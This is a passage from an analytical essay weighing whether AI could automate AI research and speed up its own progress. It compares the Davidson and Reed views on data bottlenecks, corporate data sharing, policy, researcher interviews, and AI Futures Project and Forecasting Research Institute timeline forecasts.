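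The slowdown from missing human data could change from one step to the next if the share of compute needed to make replacement data changes, though a constant slowdown is a reasonable first guess. Suppose an AI company uses a third of its compute to make data, leaving two thirds for other research. If research slows in proportion, each step takes 1.5 times as long. If the share for making data later rises to half and then to two thirds, each step takes 2 and then 3 times as long. Some guesses reported by Transformer put data generation at around 20 percent of compute today, which would make each step take 1.25 times as long.

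There are reasons to expect that share to rise. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve as the cost of scaling becomes a constraint. Checking could also get harder as AI moves further beyond what people understand. A computer can check a superhuman mathematical proof as easily as a human one if the proof is written in Lean, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a research programme is worth five years of work.

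But better AI would also produce data with less computing. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can produce twice as many practice problems or worked solutions. Davidson expects AI eventually to learn new techniques faster than people do, so the paradigm tax might even disappear. Thousands of copies could practise a new method at once and share what they learned, which could give them more experience with it than any person has had time to gain.

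He describes this tax in two ways. In his summary, each new technique starts with no body of writing about it, so the tax applies again at every step. In his detailed argument, the tax applies only until AI's learning methods are good enough. Both versions allow acceleration. The tax would prevent it if AI's own discoveries moved further beyond human writing at each step and its learning methods didn't improve fast enough to compensate.

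A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter accepts that learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks, but suspects that an accelerating intelligence explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. This is because researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and as the field changes they have to acquire it again from a few recent results. An AI that needs thousands of examples would always be behind. Davidson replies in the essay that AI's advantages in speed and numbers could make up for poor judgement, though this would require constant checking and testing.

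A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter doubts that the rapid stage would be limited to software. They expect that by the time AI can automate AI research, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on RL environments for every aspect of office work. If so, AI would be less likely to master research first and everything else later. Much of the data Reed considers missing would also already exist, at least for work done on computers.

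No one has yet measured how the handicap changes from step to step. A growth factor as high as 1.5 seems unlikely for work that AI can check by computation, because the efficiency gains that shorten each step would also make the data quicker to produce. A factor that high seems quite possible for skills that depend on people's reactions or on slow experiments. This favours Davidson's view of the rise in research ability inside data centres, and Reed's view of many of the abilities that would have to follow.

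### Would companies hand over their data?

Much of the experience an AI would need belongs to companies that have reasons to keep it private. A firm that taught an AI its methods might help its competitors. Davidson notes that suppliers of business AI currently win customers by promising never to train on their data.

TechRadar's *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, written by the head of a data company, describes a recent example. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, announced that it would pool information about business contacts from its customers' accounts to improve everyone's records, with every account included by default. Customers objected that they had spent years cleaning their data and would get nothing for improving their rivals' tools, and HubSpot dropped the plan within days.

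The same article points out that companies have shared data before when the terms were clear. In the 1990s, catalogue retailers combined their sales records so that each could find new customers. No member could see a rival's customer list, and any retailer that stopped contributing no longer received data. But those retailers expected to stay in business with the same staff. A firm that records all its employees at work may be helping to build its own replacement, so the precedent probably makes sharing look easier than it would be.

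Davidson thinks the AI company could pay firms enough to get their data. An AI trained on a firm's data could earn far more across the economy than the firm could alone, so there should be a price that suits both sides. He also gives an example of how this could fail. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make a profit of $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third firm owns the only scarce resource left and takes $4 of the $5. The two sellers then share $1, which is less than the $2 they made before.

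Selling isn't stable even if all three firms agree to share the $9 equally, because any one of them could make $4 instead of $3 by holding out. A contract that takes effect only if all three sign could fix this, since a firm that refused would go back to making $1. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is. Such a contract would also be hard to arrange in an industry with thousands of firms.

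Alternatively, the AI company could train a separate model for each customer and promise not to use it anywhere else. This protects the firm's secrets but gives up the pooled data. A firm with 20 people in a particular job would need almost 17 years to record 333 years of experience, and in four months it would record less than seven years' worth. That might be plenty if the AI learns like a human apprentice, but today's models might learn almost nothing useful from so little data.

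Employees may refuse to train their replacements, and the law may restrict the use of customers' records, though Davidson thinks the legal barriers are weaker than they look. He argues that companies would find it difficult to hold out once a competitor had adopted AI and cut its costs. This seems right for industries such as software or retail, but a public hospital or a government department faces less competition and could hold out for much longer. Its data may also be among the hardest to replace.

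### What each view implies for policy

Policymakers are increasingly concerned about AI that companies use internally before releasing it. Reed thinks this focus may be misplaced. If AI has to learn from customers and workplaces, its most important improvements will happen in public view over several years, and governments will have many chances to respond. Davidson thinks an AI could become superhuman at research before most people had used anything like it. Regulators would then need information from inside the companies, such as how much AI was speeding up their research, because it would be too late to respond once the effects showed up in the economy.

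Even if Reed is right, he hasn't given a good reason to ignore internal use. His argument makes an exception for programming, and breaking into computer systems is largely a programming skill, so an AI could be dangerous in that field without having other practical skills. What AI can do with software alone can therefore justify rules for internal use, whether or not general superintelligence would soon follow.

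The two views also differ on who would have power. Reed thinks that organisations with detailed records of real work have far more bargaining power than they realise and should use it, as he says Ukraine is doing. He thinks this could be especially important for Europe, which has little chance of building the leading models but has plenty of scientific and industrial data. He also warns that AI companies might respond by entering one industry after another themselves, so that they no longer need permission to collect the data.

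If Davidson is right, data holders could lose that bargaining power quickly. The better AI becomes at learning from a few examples, the less a large archive is worth, and an AI company could get what it needed from whichever firm sold first. Data holders who agreed with him would want to negotiate before AI research was automated, perhaps for shares in the AI company. Those who agreed with Reed could wait. An archive of unusual cases, or of outcomes that took decades to observe, would keep much of its value whichever of them is right.

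## What researchers and forecasters expect

Davidson and Reed describe a stage of AI research that nobody has reached. Today's AI researchers are closest to it, and several interviewers have asked them what limits their work.

### What researchers say holds them back

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how they spent their time and what AI would need to do to take over their work. All eight said that writing and debugging code took a lot of time. Planning seemed to take much less time, though six stressed its importance. The researchers thought AI would need to become more reliable, more original and better at open-ended planning.

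One of the eight described a problem with feedback. If an AI agent tries a method from a paper and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon run and debug experiments by itself. Those six now look too pessimistic, since agents did all the engineering in the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026.

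Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, and that compute kept growing at its usual rate. This would provide 900 times as much research labour.

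Most of the five said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said experiments were already queued for chips. Another emphasised the need for real-world data in robotics, protein folding and fusion reactors, and thought the best use of so much extra thinking might be to build laboratories that produce physical results faster.

The five also estimated how much faster AI would progress. Dividing the normal time by the time in the scenario gives these speedups:

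| Researcher | Next 3 to 5 years' progress | Next 10 years' progress | Next 30 to 60 years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | | |
| 3 | | | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | |

Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress that fades, which makes sense if the easy improvements run out and chips become the limit. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow.

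In the equal-weight formula for research output, multiplying labour by 900 doubles output if σ is 0.5 and raises it 30-fold if σ is 1. All five researchers' estimates in the table are below 30, which in this formula implies a σ below 1, meaning that labour and compute are complements. The comparison is rough because the formula holds compute fixed.

Researchers disagreed widely about how much AI could speed up experiments by running them at a smaller scale. One guessed 5 percent, and another guessed a factor of ten. Results from small experiments can be misleading, because a method that works on large models may not work on small ones. One researcher pointed out that training on human ratings works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2.

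### The 2025 interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the largest and newest of these studies. They invited 182 people, found through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops, professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier participants. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. The questions covered whether AI would automate AI research, how this would happen and what might hinder it.

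Participants mentioned compute as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One participant who mentioned data said it determines how far self-improvement can go. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was validating ideas, because an AI can easily produce a thousand but someone has to work out which are good.

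More participants worried about compute than about data, but the count of five for data probably understates how many saw a shortage of data or feedback. Much of the concern about ideas is also about data and feedback. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, explains that it is hard to create training data for ideas that change a whole field, and that nobody has an answer key showing which hypotheses will succeed. The count also includes only what came up in a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes, so the other 20 participants didn't necessarily think data was plentiful.

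Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Of the 25 participants, 21 had a clear view, and 12 of those expected current trends to be enough. But 16 of the 25 were sceptical at some point that each improvement would speed up the next.

Participants explained the split in several ways. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and the companies have reasons to exaggerate. But company researchers have seen up close how progress beat expectations. So they could be better or worse judges than academics, and the interviews can't show which.

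All three studies covered AI research. Researchers who wait every day for chips will naturally name compute as the limit, but they have no special knowledge of how much data an AI would need to run a hospital. The interviews are therefore weak evidence against Reed's view.

### What the AI Futures Project assumes

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

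The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought the dates slightly closer and introduced a new method. Let $u$ be the number of times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain, $u - 1$, keeps doubling every $\tau$ months:

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/\tau}$$

Kokotajlo estimates that $u_0$ is 2 today, that the gain, $u - 1$, doubles every five months ($\tau$), and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a $u$ of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

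His estimate of today's speedup relies partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. He regards 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the smallest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to about April 2030. Doubling $\tau$ to ten months would have nearly the same effect.

Data doesn't appear in this formula, so a data shortage could only show up as a longer doubling time. Lifland says the group's full model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. He guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen the timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

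The group has recently paid more attention to feedback delays. Its model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a software improvement, which makes very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also allows for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both adjustments cover delays within AI development, but not the time an AI might need to gather experience in other industries.

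Halstead also mentions early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. This is directly relevant to what the interviewed researchers expected to be hardest. However, the test used tasks with checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence about choices that take years to prove right.

All of the group's dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption may not hold. According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. If governments did slow AI development, the Automated Coder could arrive years after 2028 without refuting the forecast.

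### From 2028 to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey of April and May 2026. The question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that

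- can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job
- costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

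The experts' estimate of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI will happen eventually, which makes AGI look closer than they think it is. They give that assumption an 80 percent chance of being true, so the overall chance is about 40 percent by 2050 and doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and the experts' 2050 are almost 22 years apart, but the Automated Coder only has to do one job at one company. Halstead's AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is much closer to the institute's AGI. He thinks it quite unlikely that going from the Automated Coder to this AI would take more than five years, once AI also speeds up hardware development. Adding five years to Kokotajlo's date gives 2033, so if the AI Futures Project is right about the speed of this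 later stage, the different milestones explain at most about five of the 22 years.

The institute's other requirements explain some of the rest. A company might have AGI and not sell it. Half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves. The system might be too expensive at first, or the panel might be slow to agree. The experts could also be allowing for regulation, which the AI Futures Project leaves out. Delays like these could easily add a few years, but it would be surprising if they added 17.

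Most of the gap therefore seems to be real disagreement, and the same survey helps show where it lies. The median expert expected that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. That milestone is much easier than replacing a company's programmers, but the panel still expects considerable progress in software this decade. It then expects AI to need about 20 more years before it can do every other kind of office work, whereas the AI Futures Project expects that stage to take a few years at most.

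Reed's argument implies a long interval, but the dates alone can't show that panelists had his reasons in mind. Some may expect AI to need an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Forecasts of what AI will do to the world

A few forecasts cover AI's effects separately from its abilities. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters assumed that AI had achieved certain results and then forecast what would follow.

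*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises forecasts of the speed of AI research. Experts gave a 20 percent chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters gave 8 percent. Estimates rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That must refer mainly to the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20 percent.

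Even when these forecasters assumed a very capable AI researcher, they thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely. The safety report mentions one possible reason. Researchers need a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. However, the groups were so small that one or two different participants could have changed the medians.

Experts who expect AGI to arrive late can still expect AI to have large effects. On average, Forecasting Research Institute experts gave a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity did, including a 35 percent chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. Their figures imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so they evidently expect AI to transform society before it can do every job.

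### How good are these forecasts?

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on tests. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in late 2025 how well the best AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

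The 2026 survey had a similar problem. Experts expected the best model at the end of the year to succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks of up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. According to Field, the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every six months since 2019. At that rate, models would succeed 80 percent of the time on eight-hour tasks around the start of 2027, three years before the experts' median date.

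AI researchers have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recounts that in 2022 they expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until around 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. In one year, their median date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

The AI Futures Project has tended to predict faster progress than has occurred. It estimates that AI has progressed 70 to 90 percent as fast as AI 2027 predicted. Lifland's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. His own guess was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

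Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked individuals with good records. Nearly all of those who changed their predicted dates for AGI during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They were probably reacting to the same recent news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

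Experts' forecasts were most clearly too cautious about programming and other tasks that a computer can score at once, where both sides expect rapid progress. Most results for work with slow feedback aren't in, so nobody can yet say whether the same experts are also too cautious about it. Their errors so far therefore don't show that AGI will come much sooner than they expect. If AI can do eight-hour software tasks in 2027, AGI might come three years sooner, or it might come no sooner and the interval between the two might be three years longer.

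The interviewed researchers know that experiments wait for chips today, and the wait would presumably get worse if they had 900 times as many colleagues and few extra chips. But none of them has worked under those conditions, so they can only guess how much better experiments could become with so much more thought behind each one. Their guesses ranged from 10 percent faster to five times faster.
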